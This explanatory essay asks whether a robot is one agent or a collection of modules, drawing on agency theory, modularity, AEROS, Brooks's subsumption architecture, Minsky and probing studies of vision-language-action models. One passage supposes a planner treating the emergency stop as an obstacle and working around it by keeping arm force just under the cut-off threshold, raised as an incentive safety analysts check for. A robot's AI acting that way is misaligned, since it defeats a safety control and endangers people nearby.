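# Is a robot one agent or a collection of modules? The proposed tests and the evidence

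## What the question asks

Roboticists, philosophers and AI safety researchers ask whether a robot is one agent or a collection of modules because a machine that clears a table or sorts parcels normally runs several programs at once. One turns camera images into a list of objects, another plans a sequence of steps, and another moves the joints, while a safety circuit cuts the power if something goes wrong. People still talk about "the robot" as a single thing that saw the cup and picked it up. That description may be accurate or merely convenient, and researchers have proposed several tests for telling which.

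### A robot with four parts

A hypothetical kitchen robot has a vision model, a neural network that turns camera images into a list of objects and their positions. Its planner, a language model like those behind chatbots, turns that list and a spoken request into a series of steps in words. The planner runs on the manufacturer's server in another city. The arm controller is a smaller network, trained on recorded human demonstrations, that generates joint movements many times a second to carry out a step such as "grasp the pan". The emergency stop is a circuit with no learning in it that cuts power to the motors when the arm meets too much resistance or somebody presses a red button.

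Real robots have a similar division of labour. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) summarises what the company Figure has published about Helix 02, its control system for humanoid robots. The top layer interprets scenes and language and puts behaviours in order. The middle layer turns the resulting goals into joint targets 200 times a second, and the bottom layer tracks those targets with motor commands 1,000 times a second.

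The robot system is the body and all the software that moves it, including software on remote computers. The kitchen robot system therefore includes the planner's server. A module is a part with its own function that exchanges limited information with the other parts through an interface. An agent is a system that is distinct from its surroundings and selects its actions to pursue a goal.

Under these definitions, a thing built out of modules can be one agent, and a single module can be an agent too. The alternatives to "one agent" are therefore "several agents" and "no agent". Bryson, in *Modular Representations of Cognitive Phenomena in AI, Psychology and Neuroscience*, describes both ways of combining modules. In Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, many simple specialists make up one mind, and the specialist for play competes with the specialist for eating. In multi-agent systems, each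 module is a complete program with its own store of knowledge. Bryson suspects that engineers who build a multi-agent system on one platform, with a fairly fixed architecture, may misunderstand their own work and should think of it as a single modular agent.

### What makes something an agent

Philosophers have mostly taken deliberate human action as their model of agency, and Pacherie points out in *Agency* (2026) that this makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde took single cells as their basic case and set three conditions. A system must define its own boundary instead of having an observer draw one (individuality), be a source of activity in its surroundings (interactional asymmetry), and act according to a norm of its own that it can fail to meet (normativity). A gas in a container meets none of these.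 A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor follows no norm. A kitten gets the warmth it needs, but its mother is the source of the activity that provides it. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

It is hard to define what makes a system the source of an action, because the system and its environment physically influence each other. Energy is a poor criterion, because a gliding bird uses very little of its own. Statistical correlation is not much better, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it look the same for nearly the whole way down. Barandiaran and colleagues start with two symmetrical equations, dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E), where S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. Both equations hold under a set of conditions Q. A third equation, Δp = H(S),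 where p is some subset of Q, adds the asymmetry and holds only for a stretch of time. It means that the system's own state sometimes changes the conditions under which the system and its environment affect each other. When the kitchen robot closes its gripper on a pan handle, the pan starts moving with the arm instead of independently of it, which is a change in p. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often chooses what counts as a condition and what counts as a variable, which is close to the claim that agency is relative to a frame of description.

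Their full definition also includes adaptivity, though not as a fourth condition on the list. The changes a system makes to how it interacts with its environment must help sustain some of the processes that make up the system. The bacterium's swimming, for example, brings in the food that its metabolism runs on.

By this standard the kitchen robot is not an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues think people call robots agents because the mechanical structure holds the pieces together and because the whole performs in a way that an observer finds useful. Neither gives the robot a boundary that it makes itself. The household sets the robot's norm, a clean pan, and their definition excludes systems that only optimise a function somebody else has fixed. Washing pans also does nothing to keep the robot's parts in working order. Barandiaran and colleagues add that a sub-system that did all the regulating,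 with a fixed norm, would act as an outside constraint on the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the common idea that a robot is one agent because one program is in charge.

A test this strict gives nearly every existing robot the same verdict, so it cannot distinguish one robot system from another. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) proposes a less strict test. An agent needs perception, intent, some weighing of what matters at the moment, constraint and feedback, each at least in part, but its goals may come from outside. Ferreira also warns against judging agency by a checklist of components. A system may have a model, a memory, tools and a planner and still not be an agent, because agency depends on how the parts are organised. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but the warning applies to the kitchen robot, which would have the same list of parts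 if the planner's output went to a printer instead of the arm. The definition of an agent given above follows Ferreira in allowing a designer or user to supply the goals.

### What makes something a module

Psychologists have argued over modules since Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor listed nine features and counted a system as modular if it had most of them "to some interesting extent". The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Modularity of Mind* (2009), and the right-hand column applies them to the kitchen robot.

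| Feature | Meaning | In the kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | Deals with a narrow subject matter | The emergency stop deals with resistance and one button; the planner deals with anything that fits into words |
| Mandatory operation | Runs whenever its input arrives | The vision model processes every image, useful or not |
| Limited central accessibility | Its intermediate steps are closed to the rest | The planner receives the object list and nothing from the vision network's inner layers |
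| Fast processing | Takes about half a second or less | True of the controller and the stop; a planner may take longer |
| Informational encapsulation | Cannot draw on information stored elsewhere | The vision model has the images and its own trained parameters |
| Shallow outputs | Cheap to compute and not very specific | "Pan", without its owner or history |
| Fixed neural architecture | Has circuitry of its own | Each part has its own network or circuit |
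| Characteristic breakdown | Can fail while the rest goes on working | A dirty lens disables vision and leaves the planner intact |
| Characteristic development | Matures on a largely inborn schedule | No clear counterpart in a trained network |

Encapsulation matters most. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. The kitchen robot could have a similar illusion if its vision model listed a pan's reflection in the oven door as a second pan, even after somebody had told the planner that the household owns only one. Fodor thought that perception and language work this way, but that the central systems that settle beliefs and decide what to do are not modular. The kitchen robot fits this account quite well, with the vision model as an input system and the planner as the central one.

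Not everyone accepts the list. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), define modules by functional specialisation and drop encapsulation as a criterion. Bryson considers a specialised representation the most important mark of a module, and holds that whether a module is innate has no bearing on how it computes. Suppose training makes one region of a robot's large network responsible for grasping, while every other region has full access to that region's internal states. The region would be a module by functional specialisation but a doubtful one by Fodor's standard. The definition given above would exclude it, because that definition requires both a function and a limited exchange of information.

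### Whether, how many, and where

Whether a robot is one agent involves three questions: whether there is an agent at all, how many there are, and where each one ends. The kitchen robot shows that answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Somebody who sees pans moved from stove to sink, around obstacles and despite occasional slips, has good reason to think that something in the kitchen selects actions in pursuit of a goal, but this doesn't show how many agents there are. The planner selects steps that serve the request. The arm controller selects joint movements that serve the grasp, and would do the same for any other planner. Each arguably fits the definition of an agent, as does the whole robot, so there could be one, two or three agents depending on which we count. The emergency stop is a weaker candidate because it has only one response and no other way to achieve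 its goal. A large agent need not exclude smaller ones inside it. Barandiaran and colleagues expect most natural agents to involve several nested scales, such as metabolism, the immune system and the nervous system.

People who agree that there is one agent can still disagree about where it ends. It might end at the robot's casing, or it might include a server in another city. If the manufacturer runs a single planner for robots in two kitchens, one person can describe them as one agent with two bodies, and another can describe them as two agents that share a part. Watching the robots cook will not settle the disagreement.

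A thing can also have a clear boundary without being an agent. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) treats identifying an entity as a separate problem from describing what it does. At the time, there was no accepted formal way to identify entities, even in the simplified mathematical universes it studies. The thesis proposes a measure that picks out patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. Soap bubbles have this property, as Biehl notes, but they are not agents. Similarly, a kitchen robot with its battery removed has definite edges but performs no actions.

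### When several things make up one

Metaphysics has a general version of this problem. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, in *When Are Objects Parts?* (1987), named it the Special Composition Question: when do several things make up one thing? He found it useful to ask what someone with unlimited power would have to do to the things to get them to compose something. He also ruled out answers that use the notion of parts and wholes, such as "cause them to have a sum".

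Both moves also apply to robots. An engineer could connect the planner to the arm controller, train the two together, or give one a veto over the other, and we can ask which of these, if any, would turn two agents into one. "Get them to act as one agent" doesn't answer the question, for the reason van Inwagen gives.

Metaphysicians' answers are less useful here because they address when things compose an object, which is different from composing an agent. Some hold that any things at all compose a further thing, so a robot's planner and a kitchen sink compose something. Others hold that composition never happens. Van Inwagen himself holds that several things compose something only when their activity constitutes a life, which implies that robots do not exist. None of these views distinguishes a robot that is one agent from a robot that is several.

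In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) face the same question in a practical setting, because they want to compare awareness in systems as different as a drone swarm and a network that reads medical images. By awareness they mean how well a system can take in information, keep it and use it when acting towards a goal. They ask that an evaluation suit the system's domain, cover several dimensions, predict performance on tasks while describing more general abilities, and work at any scale. They advise against fixing the scale in advance. Testing single drones reveals little about the swarm, because some abilities arise only when the drones interact, but treating every collection of components as one unified agent can hide differences that matter.

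They support the broader point about combining abilities with an experiment on a warehouse swarm, in which researchers varied how precisely the robots could locate boxes and how much they could find out about their own faults. The swarm was not most efficient when both abilities were at their highest level. This is only one scenario, but testing each ability separately would have missed the result. Meertens and colleagues leave the composition question open and note that little guidance exists for choosing between an individual and a collective framework. An evaluator who starts out neutral about the kitchen robot therefore still needs grounds for settling on a scale.

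### What depends on the answer

To look for incentives, meaning outcomes that would serve an agent's goal, a safety analyst must first decide what the agent is. If the agent is the planner alone, the emergency stop is part of its surroundings and an obstacle to getting the pan clean. The analyst should then check for plans that work around the stop, such as keeping the arm's force just under the threshold. If the agent is the whole robot system, the stop is one of its own parts, rather like a reflex, and the analyst can easily overlook the incentive to work around it.

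The choice also affects what an evaluator tests. Vision, planning and grasping may each score well alone while the robot as a whole fails. *Physical AI* describes one way this can happen. When parts update at different rates, a controller may receive outdated information about the body or its contacts. In the kitchen, the gripper might close on the place where the pan was before somebody nudged it.

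The question also affects who answers for an action. Ferreira separates the principal, on whose behalf an agent acts, from the owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. These may be different parties, as when a vendor operates an agent for a customer. If the manufacturer's planner and the household's arm belong to one agent acting for the household, responsibility for a scalded hand traces back to one principal, but if they are two agents, it may trace back to two, though legal liability is a separate question.

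There are five proposed tests of whether a robot's parts make up one agent. Under the single decision-maker test, they do if one part or process holds control authority, the power to decide which action the robot takes when its parts propose different ones. Under the shared representations test, they do if they draw on the same internal states that carry information about the world and the task. Under the common objective test, they do if they all work to increase the same quantity. Under the test of agreement between beliefs, plans and actions, they do if what the robot system registers, plans and does is consistent. Under the end-to-end accountability test, they do if somebody can trace an outcome back through every part and find a single answer to who is responsible for it.

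## A single decision-maker in control

Under the single decision-maker test, a robot is one agent if one part holds its identity, memory, model of the world and control authority, and the other parts only carry out what that part calls for. This matches what people usually picture when they say that a robot picked up a cup, which is that one thing inside it decided to. The kitchen robot would pass if its planner stayed the same program from one day to the next, stored a record of which pans the robot had washed, kept track of where everything was, and had final control over every movement of the arm.

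### A robot with one agent by design

*AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) turns this test into a rule for building robots, the Single-Agent Robot Principle. It defines a robot system as R = (A, E, Π). A is the one persistent agent, which keeps its identity, memory, world model and authority to decide across all tasks. E is a set of Embodied Capability Modules, packages that engineers can install and remove like phone apps. Π is a set of safety rules that a separate software layer, the runtime, enforces.

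A module for cleaning tables contains skills (such as wiping), the models and tools those skills need, and lists of its permissions and other dependencies. The module has no identity or memory of its own.

The agent's internal state is s = (m, w), where m is its memory and w its world model. In each cycle, the agent receives an observation o, and its planner F produces a task τ = F(o, s), which is a sequence of skills. The agent calls the next skill, which returns a proposed action. The runtime allows the action if and only if it satisfies every safety rule. The result produces a new observation, and the cycle starts again.

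One objection is that the agent in such a robot may consist of a language model, a vision network and a motion controller, so counting them as one agent looks arbitrary. Qin and colleagues reply that the agents are exactly those components that have a lasting identity, a goal and decision-making authority of their own. Anything that keeps no state and waits for a call is a tool. By this criterion, the kitchen robot's arm controller is a tool, because it keeps no goal once the grasp is over. But a language model that starts afresh with every request is also a tool. If the planner works that way, the kitchen robot has no agent unless the software around the planner counts as part of the planner.

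### What the AEROS trials measured

Qin and colleagues tested AEROS on a simulated seven-jointed arm with three tasks: making dumplings, cleaning a table and fetching an object. They made certain steps fail at random, 30% to 40% of the time depending on the task, and ran 100 trials per condition. For comparison, they built a fixed sequence of skills with no retries, a behaviour tree (a branching structure of steps and fallbacks common in robotics), and an imitation of ProgPrompt, a system in which a language model writes the robot's plan as a program. The last two each had a limit of three tries. They also ran AEROS with one component switched off at a time.

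| Design | Dumplings | Table | Fetching | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 73% | 57% | 73% | 67.7% |
| Behaviour tree | 95% | 90% | 93% | 92.7% |
| ProgPrompt imitation | 95% | 90% | 93% | 92.7% |
| AEROS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AEROS without safety rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AEROS without re-planning | 97% | 86% | 100% | 94.3% |
| AEROS without recovery actions | 97% | 86% | 92% | 91.7% |

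The abstract gives these results as 100% for AEROS against 92–93% and 67–73% for the alternatives, but omits the fixed sequence's 57% on the table.

These trials do not test the Single-Agent Robot Principle, because none of the designs has more than one agent. The fixed sequence, the behaviour tree and the ProgPrompt imitation each run a single series of skills from one point of control, as AEROS does. Qin and colleagues concede that single-agent and multi-agent designs still need to be rigorously compared on the same task.

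The trials compare ways of coping with failure. Without its recovery actions, which reset the scene after a failed step, AEROS does no better than the behaviour tree. The behaviour tree in the trials had no recovery actions, although the original software supports them. The behaviour tree and the ProgPrompt imitation were also limited to three tries, and when Qin and colleagues raised the failure rate to 90%, each succeeded 27.7% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, so the limit accounts for nearly the whole result. AEROS could re-plan up to ten times and succeeded in 82.3% of trials.

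The ProgPrompt imitation also used hand-written rules instead of a language model, and every trial took place in simulation. The trials did not test whether memory carries over from one session to the next, although the principle requires the agent to have persistent memory.

Qin and colleagues accept that having several agents in one robot would have real advantages. The agents could reason in parallel, different teams could develop and test them separately, and a fault in one need not spread to the others. In AEROS, the whole robot halts if its single agent crashes. For most manipulation and household work, they think having a single decision-maker matters more than these advantages, because several authorities can conflict and are hard to debug. They may well be right, but they argue from engineering experience and have no measurements to support the claim.

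### Finding the decision-maker by function

The AEROS design also shows why a diagram is a poor guide to where decisions happen. In the design, the planner belongs to the agent, and the modules have no planner and make no decisions. But in the version that Qin and colleagues tested, each module supplies its own planning skill. The dumpling module, for example, contains the rule that inspects the state of the world, lists the remaining steps and picks the next one.

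*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) offers a way to identify a robot's decision-maker by its function rather than by its name. The paper calls this layer "Embodied System 2", after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. The layer interprets what the user wants, reasons about goals and constraints, directs the robot's skills and tools, and checks the results so that it can adapt. System 1 supplies skills such as grasping, and System 0 controls the body in real time.

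A component or set of components acts as System 2 if and only if it makes two kinds of decision. It decides how to proceed, either by choosing the next subgoal and the skill for it or by choosing to continue, retry, re-plan, ask or stop. It also judges from evidence whether the last step or the whole task achieved its goal. Both kinds of decision must be identifiable from outside, either in the component's output or through a controlled replacement experiment. In the kitchen, an engineer could swap the planner for a different one, change nothing else, and see whether the robot chose different steps and reacted differently to a failed grasp.

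Suppose the kitchen robot's planner sends six steps to the arm controller and doesn't check the results. If the gripper slips off the pan, the arm will still move to the sink and carry out the steps for putting the pan down. This planner decides how to proceed but never judges an outcome, so it implements only part of System 2. Adding a program that scores each camera image for whether the gripper holds a pan would not be enough, because the score must also affect what the robot does next. The planner, the scoring program and the software that feeds the score back into the next plan could together act as System 2.

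Grid Robotics counts the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory, as part of System 2. This addresses the problem of a language model that starts afresh at every request, since the harness can hold the memory the model lacks. Including the surrounding software also fits AEROS fairly well. After every step, the planning skills run again on an updated world model, so the planning skills, the world model and the software that calls the skills plausibly meet the definition together, although none does alone. The "one part" in the single decision-maker test may therefore be several programs.

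Inspection is not always enough to apply the criterion. Vision-language-action models are neural networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Some, such as Figure's Helix, have two modules, and the upper one passes down only a latent vector, a list of numbers whose meaning is set during training. Grid Robotics declines to call its upper module System 2 unless replacement experiments support the label.

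The definition has two gaps as a test of whether a robot is one agent. First, it describes a role but doesn't limit how many components can fill it. Suppose the kitchen robot had one planner for cooking and another for washing up, and each chose its own steps and checked its own results. Both would act as System 2, and it would still be unclear which one gets to use the arm. Second, the definition doesn't address whether the robot remains the same agent over time.

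The criterion doesn't depend on speed either. A large model may take tens of seconds to make one decision while the skills it has called keep the arm moving. Grid Robotics accepts that System 1 and System 0 make their own decisions about movement, within the scope System 2 delegates to them. The requirement that the other parts "only carry out what that part calls for" therefore has to allow them a good deal of discretion in how they do it.

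### Brooks's robot without a centre

Some robots have no part that even resembles a decision-maker. The best-known design of this kind is the subsumption architecture, which Brooks (1986) introduced in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*. Brooks built a complete control system for one simple behaviour, debugged it, left it unchanged, and added the next behaviour as a layer on top. Other builders divided control into stages such as sensing, mapping, planning and motor control, all of which had to exist before the robot could move. Each layer in Brooks's design consists of small modules that send messages along fixed wires. The modules share no memory, and none is in charge of the others in its layer.

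Layer 0 keeps the robot from touching anything:

- The Sonar module turns the readings of twelve sonar sensors into a map of nearby obstacles.
- Feelforce treats every obstacle on the map as a force pushing the robot away, and adds the forces up.
- If the total is large enough, Runaway sends a heading to Turn, which rotates the robot and passes the command on to Forward.
- Collide monitors the same map and sends a halt signal whenever something is directly ahead, whether or not the robot is moving.

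With only this layer running, the robot settled in an open space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doorways.

Layer 1 makes the robot wander. Its Wander module produces a new heading about every ten seconds, and its Avoid module combines that heading with the force from layer 0 to get a direction that avoids obstacles. Turn must then receive Avoid's command instead of Runaway's. Brooks arranged this through suppression, in which a message on a wire from the higher layer replaces the usual input to a lower module for a fixed time. Inhibition only blocks a module's output, so any message the module sends during the fixed time is lost. Runaway keeps computing headings and receives no signal that they no longer reach the wheels.

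Layer 2 makes the robot explore. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, the Whenlook module inhibits wandering and starts a search for a corridor of free space. Pathplan then sends headings towards the corridor. These headings suppress the random ones from Wander but still pass through Avoid, which adjusts them to steer the robot around obstacles.

The physical robot spent a few hours moving around a laboratory and a machine room. When people walked in front of it, it went round them and still reached its goal. Sometimes a sonar error placed the goal behind a wall, and the robot stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall roughly cancelled out. The whenlook module then detected that the robot was idle and began a new search. The robot has no module for giving up, although anybody watching would have said that it had given up and tried somewhere else. The demonstration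 was small, the people took care to move slowly, and sonar replaced the unfinished vision system, but the behaviour was coherent.

Brooks's robot fails every part of the single decision-maker test. No part of it holds an identity, each module keeps its own data, and control of the wheels passes between layers. Layer 2 comes closest to System 2, since it picks a destination, estimates when the robot has arrived and starts again if the robot gets stuck. But it doesn't interpret anyone's request, and Avoid can change any heading it sends. Brooks thought one could view the control system as "a system of agents each busy with their own solipsist world".

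### The society of mind

Minsky's society of mind also began with a robot. According to *Examining the Society of Mind*, Minsky and Seymour Papert spent several years with their students building a machine that stacked children's blocks. They needed hundreds of small programs, such as Move, See and Grasp, to make one working Builder. No method of seeing worked well by itself. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from vision alone, so it also had to use knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. Minsky calls such programs agents, although most are so simple that "module" would be the better word.

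Minsky proposed the principle of non-compromise to explain what happens when the specialists disagree. According to MIT's *Glossary of Terms*, the longer an agent's subordinates remain in conflict, the weaker the agent becomes against its own competitors. If playing with blocks and playing with dolls remain deadlocked, play as a whole weakens, and eating may take over without a referee having to judge between blocks and dolls.

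Minsky also adds managers. *Papert's Principle* (Minsky, 1988) describes a group of agents that compare quantities. An administrator called Appearance answers "more" when the agent Tall is active and "less" when Thin is active. When something looks both taller and thinner, Appearance gives no answer and the question passes to other agencies. Higher up, what Minsky calls a B-brain is connected only to another part of the brain, and can supervise that part without understanding the problems it is working on. The single decision-maker test puts supervision and knowledge of the world in the same part, whereas in Minsky's society they can be in different parts.

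### Arbitration as a job of its own

Arbitration means deciding which part of a system controls its behaviour. In *Modularity and Specialized Learning*, Bryson says it makes the behaviour of semi-independent modules coherent, and she describes Brooks's wires and Minsky's competing agencies as forms of it. She explains that arbitration is hard to leave to the modules because a module can recognise when it is able to act, but needs information about everything else that is going on to recognise when it should.

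Bryson's example is a robot that patrols an office building. At some junctions, the correct turn depends on where the robot has just been or where it still needs to go, which it can't determine from what is in view. The direction it is facing is an unreliable clue, because it may have turned to avoid somebody in the corridor. Bryson therefore makes arbitration a separate module with a short record of recent decisions. The other modules can then work without information about one another's priorities, and the arbitration module doesn't need the details of how they recognise a doorway or avoid a chair.

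Roboticists had practical reasons to move in this direction. According to Bryson, arbitration becomes exponentially harder to program as designers add behaviours and make them more complex. Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999), in *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates*, report that even researchers who liked Brooks's approach often criticised the inflexible way it resolves conflicts. They compare two ways to improve on it. In one, each competing part has a separate inhibitory connection to every other part, so the strongest shuts the rest down. This takes n(n − 1) connections for n parts, or 90 for ten parts, and an eleventh part adds 20 more. In the other, all the parts send bids to a central switch. This needs far fewer connections, and engineers can change the switch without disturbing anything else.

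Prescott and colleagues argue that vertebrates have a central switch that chooses between competing demands for the muscles. Much of the vertebrate brain has layers like those in Brooks's robot. A rat whose cerebral cortex has been removed still looks for food, keeps up its weight, and fights or escapes when attacked, though clumsily. This counts against the view that an animal is one agent because its most sophisticated part controls the rest. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, are connected to many of the layers, and Prescott and colleagues propose that their main function is to act as the switch. This hypothesis draws on both anatomy and behaviour, but even if it is correct, it would not prove that a robot needs a central switch.

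Pattie Maes, another behaviour-based roboticist, argued that a central mechanism for selecting actions would become a bottleneck and make a robot sluggish. In *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, Bryson looked at how four traditions of agent design had changed over about 15 years and found them converging on three features: modules, a hierarchy for selecting actions, and a separate process that monitors the surroundings and can shift the agent's attention. She takes this as evidence that the features are useful, but the evidence is only moderately strong because, as she admits, a useless feature can spread along with useful ones in a popular architecture.

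### Does arbitration rescue the test?

A defender of the single decision-maker test could say that arbitration is the decision-maker. This works reasonably well for Bryson's patrol robot, which has a module that keeps a history and determines what happens next, but badly for Brooks's robot, where arbitration consists of a few wires with timers. Before that robot moved, Brooks himself had decided which layer should take priority. If fixed wiring counts as a decision-maker, it is hard to name a working robot that lacks one.

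Another reply is to accept the result and count Brooks's robot as several agents. Brooks's remark supports this, but the individual modules are poor candidates for agents. The collide module sends its only signal whenever its condition holds, so it selects nothing. A whole layer is a better candidate, since layer 0 alone can keep a robot from colliding with things. But layer 2 cannot steer around a chair without the layers below it, so it is at most an agent that relies on parts of other layers.

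Requiring a single decision-maker seems too strict. A central decision-maker is good evidence that a robot is one agent, but a robot can select its actions in pursuit of a goal without a central decision-maker. Brooks's robot, Minsky's society and the vertebrate brain all have a settled way of determining which part controls the body, whether by wires, competition or a central switch.

This can't simply replace the original test, though, because it is too easy to pass. An arm can make only one movement at a time, so any working robot has something that resolves conflicts. If two companies rent the same robot arm, one in the mornings and the other in the afternoons, a timer that switches control at noon settles every conflict over the arm, but nobody would say that the two companies' programs make up one agent. The timer's choice has no connection to a goal that the two programs serve together.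 Arbitration helps to show that a robot is one agent only when the winner depends on what the robot as a whole is trying to do, as it does when Whenlook stops the wandering so that the robot can look for a corridor.

### The emergency stop

The kitchen robot's planner calls for the pan to go on the top shelf. The arm meets resistance, perhaps from a cupboard door or a person, and the emergency stop cuts power to the motors. The stop overrides the planner, so the stop has control authority in this conflict.

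One answer is that the robot now has two decision-makers. The planner cannot override the stop or influence its threshold, and may not receive a signal when the stop activates. On a literal reading of the test, the robot isn't one agent, because no single part has final authority. The same problem arises in AEROS. Qin and colleagues place all decision-making authority in the agent, but the runtime, which works independently of the agent, can block anything the agent proposes.

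The other answer is that the power to veto doesn't make a module an agent. Qin and colleagues say that a watchdog, a small program that would restart the robot after a crash, would not be an agent because it would have no goals and no authority to decide. Grid Robotics takes a similar view of its event monitor, which watches for collisions and for people entering the workspace. The monitor can trigger a stop under preset rules without waiting for System 2, but it doesn't act as System 2 because it only supplies evidence and doesn't decide what that evidence means for the task. Collide did much the same job in Brooks's 1986 robot.

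Animal behaviour gives this answer some support. Prescott and colleagues say that safety-critical behaviour such as defence should be able to override other behaviour even when the trigger is weak, and a rat that flinches is still regarded as one animal. Bryson likewise allows a separate system to monitor the surroundings and take priority over the main selection of actions, and treats the whole as one agent.

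The second answer is better for the stop as described, because a circuit with only one response does not choose between responses. When somebody presses the red button, the decision comes from outside the robot system, and the circuit only transmits it. The AEROS trials also support this answer, since removing the safety rules left the success rate at 100%, but the evidence is weak because the trials included nothing for the rules to block.

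But the first answer is right that control authority is divided. Almost any robot that is safe to stand near would fail a test that required one part to have final control over everything. The test must allow parts that can only block actions, and require one part, or one group of parts working together, to choose among the remaining actions.

This exception holds only while the blocking part has little discretion. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the circuit with a trained model that monitors the kitchen, records where the children usually play, and can slow the arm, stop it or make it back away. That model selects among several actions in pursuit of a goal, so it is a good candidate for a second agent. It might qualify even if it could only block movements, because if it blocked every route to the sink except the one past the window, the model would mostly determine the arm's route, not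 the planner.

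## Shared representations and the coupling of parts

Under the shared representations test, parts that use the same internal states make up one agent. The trained safety monitor in the kitchen could store its record of where the children play in private memory or where the planner can read it. If the planner could read the record, it could keep the arm away from the window before the monitor needed to intervene, and the two programs would look more like parts of one system.

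"Shared" can mean four different things, though, and they differ in how much information about one part reaches another.

### Four kinds of sharing

Two parts of a robot can share weights, the numbers in a neural network that are set during training and normally stay fixed while the robot works. Shared weights make the parts respond alike to the same input, but they carry no information about what is happening now. If a manufacturer installs identical networks in robots in a thousand kitchens, the robots will all respond alike, but the shared weights won't give any of them information about the pans in the other kitchens.

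A shared latent vector carries current information. Instead of the words "grasp the pan", the kitchen robot's planner could pass the arm controller a list of a thousand numbers, recalculated for each camera image. The list could include details that nobody has a word for, such as the exact tilt of the handle. But the controller can use these numbers only because it was trained to work with that planner. If the household switched to another company's planner, the controller could not use the numbers it received.

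Parts of a robot that share a memory can look up what other parts recorded earlier. In *Architecture and Representations*, Hawes, Wyatt and colleagues describe robots of this kind that they built for CoSy, a European research project. Components belong to groups, each with a working memory. A component can use an entry without information about which component wrote it, and several components can improve the same entry in turn. Only a group's members and a few privileged programs, such as one that manages the robot's overall goals, can write to that group's memory.

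Parts that share a memory may not be referring to the same thing. In these robots, the vision components stored three-dimensional shapes and the language components stored logical formulas, and neither group could interpret the other's entries. Hawes and colleagues therefore added a separate memory for simplified stand-ins called proxies. Suppose a red block lies between two blue ones and somebody asks the robot to move the blue ones to the left of the red one. The vision components create a proxy for each block, with features such as colour, and the language components create proxies for the things mentioned in the request. The software compares each new proxy with the sets of proxies it has already grouped. It rules out any set with a contradictory feature, then adds the proxy to the remaining set with the most matching features. If nothing matches, it starts a new set. If there is a tie,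 it can pick at random or use another component to help decide.

Messages in words give the least access. "Grasp the pan" specifies what the arm controller should do, but not why the planner chose that pan or how certain it was of the pan's position. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) points out that language also determines which variations of a movement count as the same action, so a verb leaves out many details that a motor needs. But any component that handles English can use the message, and so can an engineer reading the log.

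Putting language and movement in one network doesn't automatically align them. According to *Lost in Reconstruction*, the designers of existing vision-language-action models did not explicitly make the models' action representations match the distinctions in language.

### Reading a variable out of a network

An engineer can read a working memory directly, but the activity inside a neural network is harder to interpret. Researchers therefore train a probe, a small extra model that predicts some fact about the world from that activity. If a simple probe succeeds, the activity contained that information in an accessible form.

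Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, probed OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model. They ran it on ten simulated tasks, each of which involved picking up a black bowl and putting it on a plate, and recorded five successful attempts at each task. At every time step, each of the network's 33 layers produced a list of 4,096 numbers, h. The probe calculates ŷ = σ(Wh + b), where W and b are numbers fitted to the recordings and σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. Each entry in ŷ estimates whether one statement about the objects ("the bowl is on the plate") or the action ("the gripper has grasped the bowl") is true.

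Two probes per layer, one trained to detect objects and one to detect actions, had accuracy above 0.90 in most layers. Information about objects was expected to be clearest in the early layers and information about actions in the later ones, but this pattern did not appear. At face value, this supports the idea of a shared representation, because information about both objects and actions was available through most of the network.

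The result is weaker than it looks. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the probing task was easy, because everything except the two bowls started in the same place in every task and the plate was always the destination. They also left the labels unbalanced. They dropped statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but if a statement was true in 5% of frames, a probe that always output "false" would still be right 95% of the time.

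Reading out the present state may also be the wrong target. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that a robot's decisions depend on what will happen if it acts. Let λ(x) be the network's internal state when the world is in state x, and let ψ be some quantity such as the height of the pan. An ordinary probe predicts ψ(x). Jeong and colleagues want to predict ψ(F_u(x)), the height after the robot has carried out a movement u. The quantity allows linear probing if, for every state and movement,

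ψ(F_u(x)) = ⟨λ(x), γ(u)⟩

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the numbers in λ(x), with weights γ(u) that depend on the movement. The quantity allows linear steering if an engineer can push λ(x) in a direction where the expected future height never falls as the push gets bigger. A state that allows both the weighted sum and linear steering contains information about what actions would lead to and also influences which action the robot takes. This is close to what it should mean for planning and movement to share a representation.

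Jeong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the robot's dynamics, a single representation can support such probes for several quantities at once, to any desired accuracy. The proof doesn't show that training produces such a representation, but they tested a version of OpenVLA and report that linear probing and steering remained competitive with much more flexible methods.

### Why matching information is not enough

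If two unconnected robots from different manufacturers stood in front of the same stove, a probe on either robot could read out the pan's position, and both readings would change when somebody moved the pan. The readings would match because both robots are looking at the same pan, even though no information passes between them. The same could be true of a planner and an arm controller within one robot if each has its own camera.

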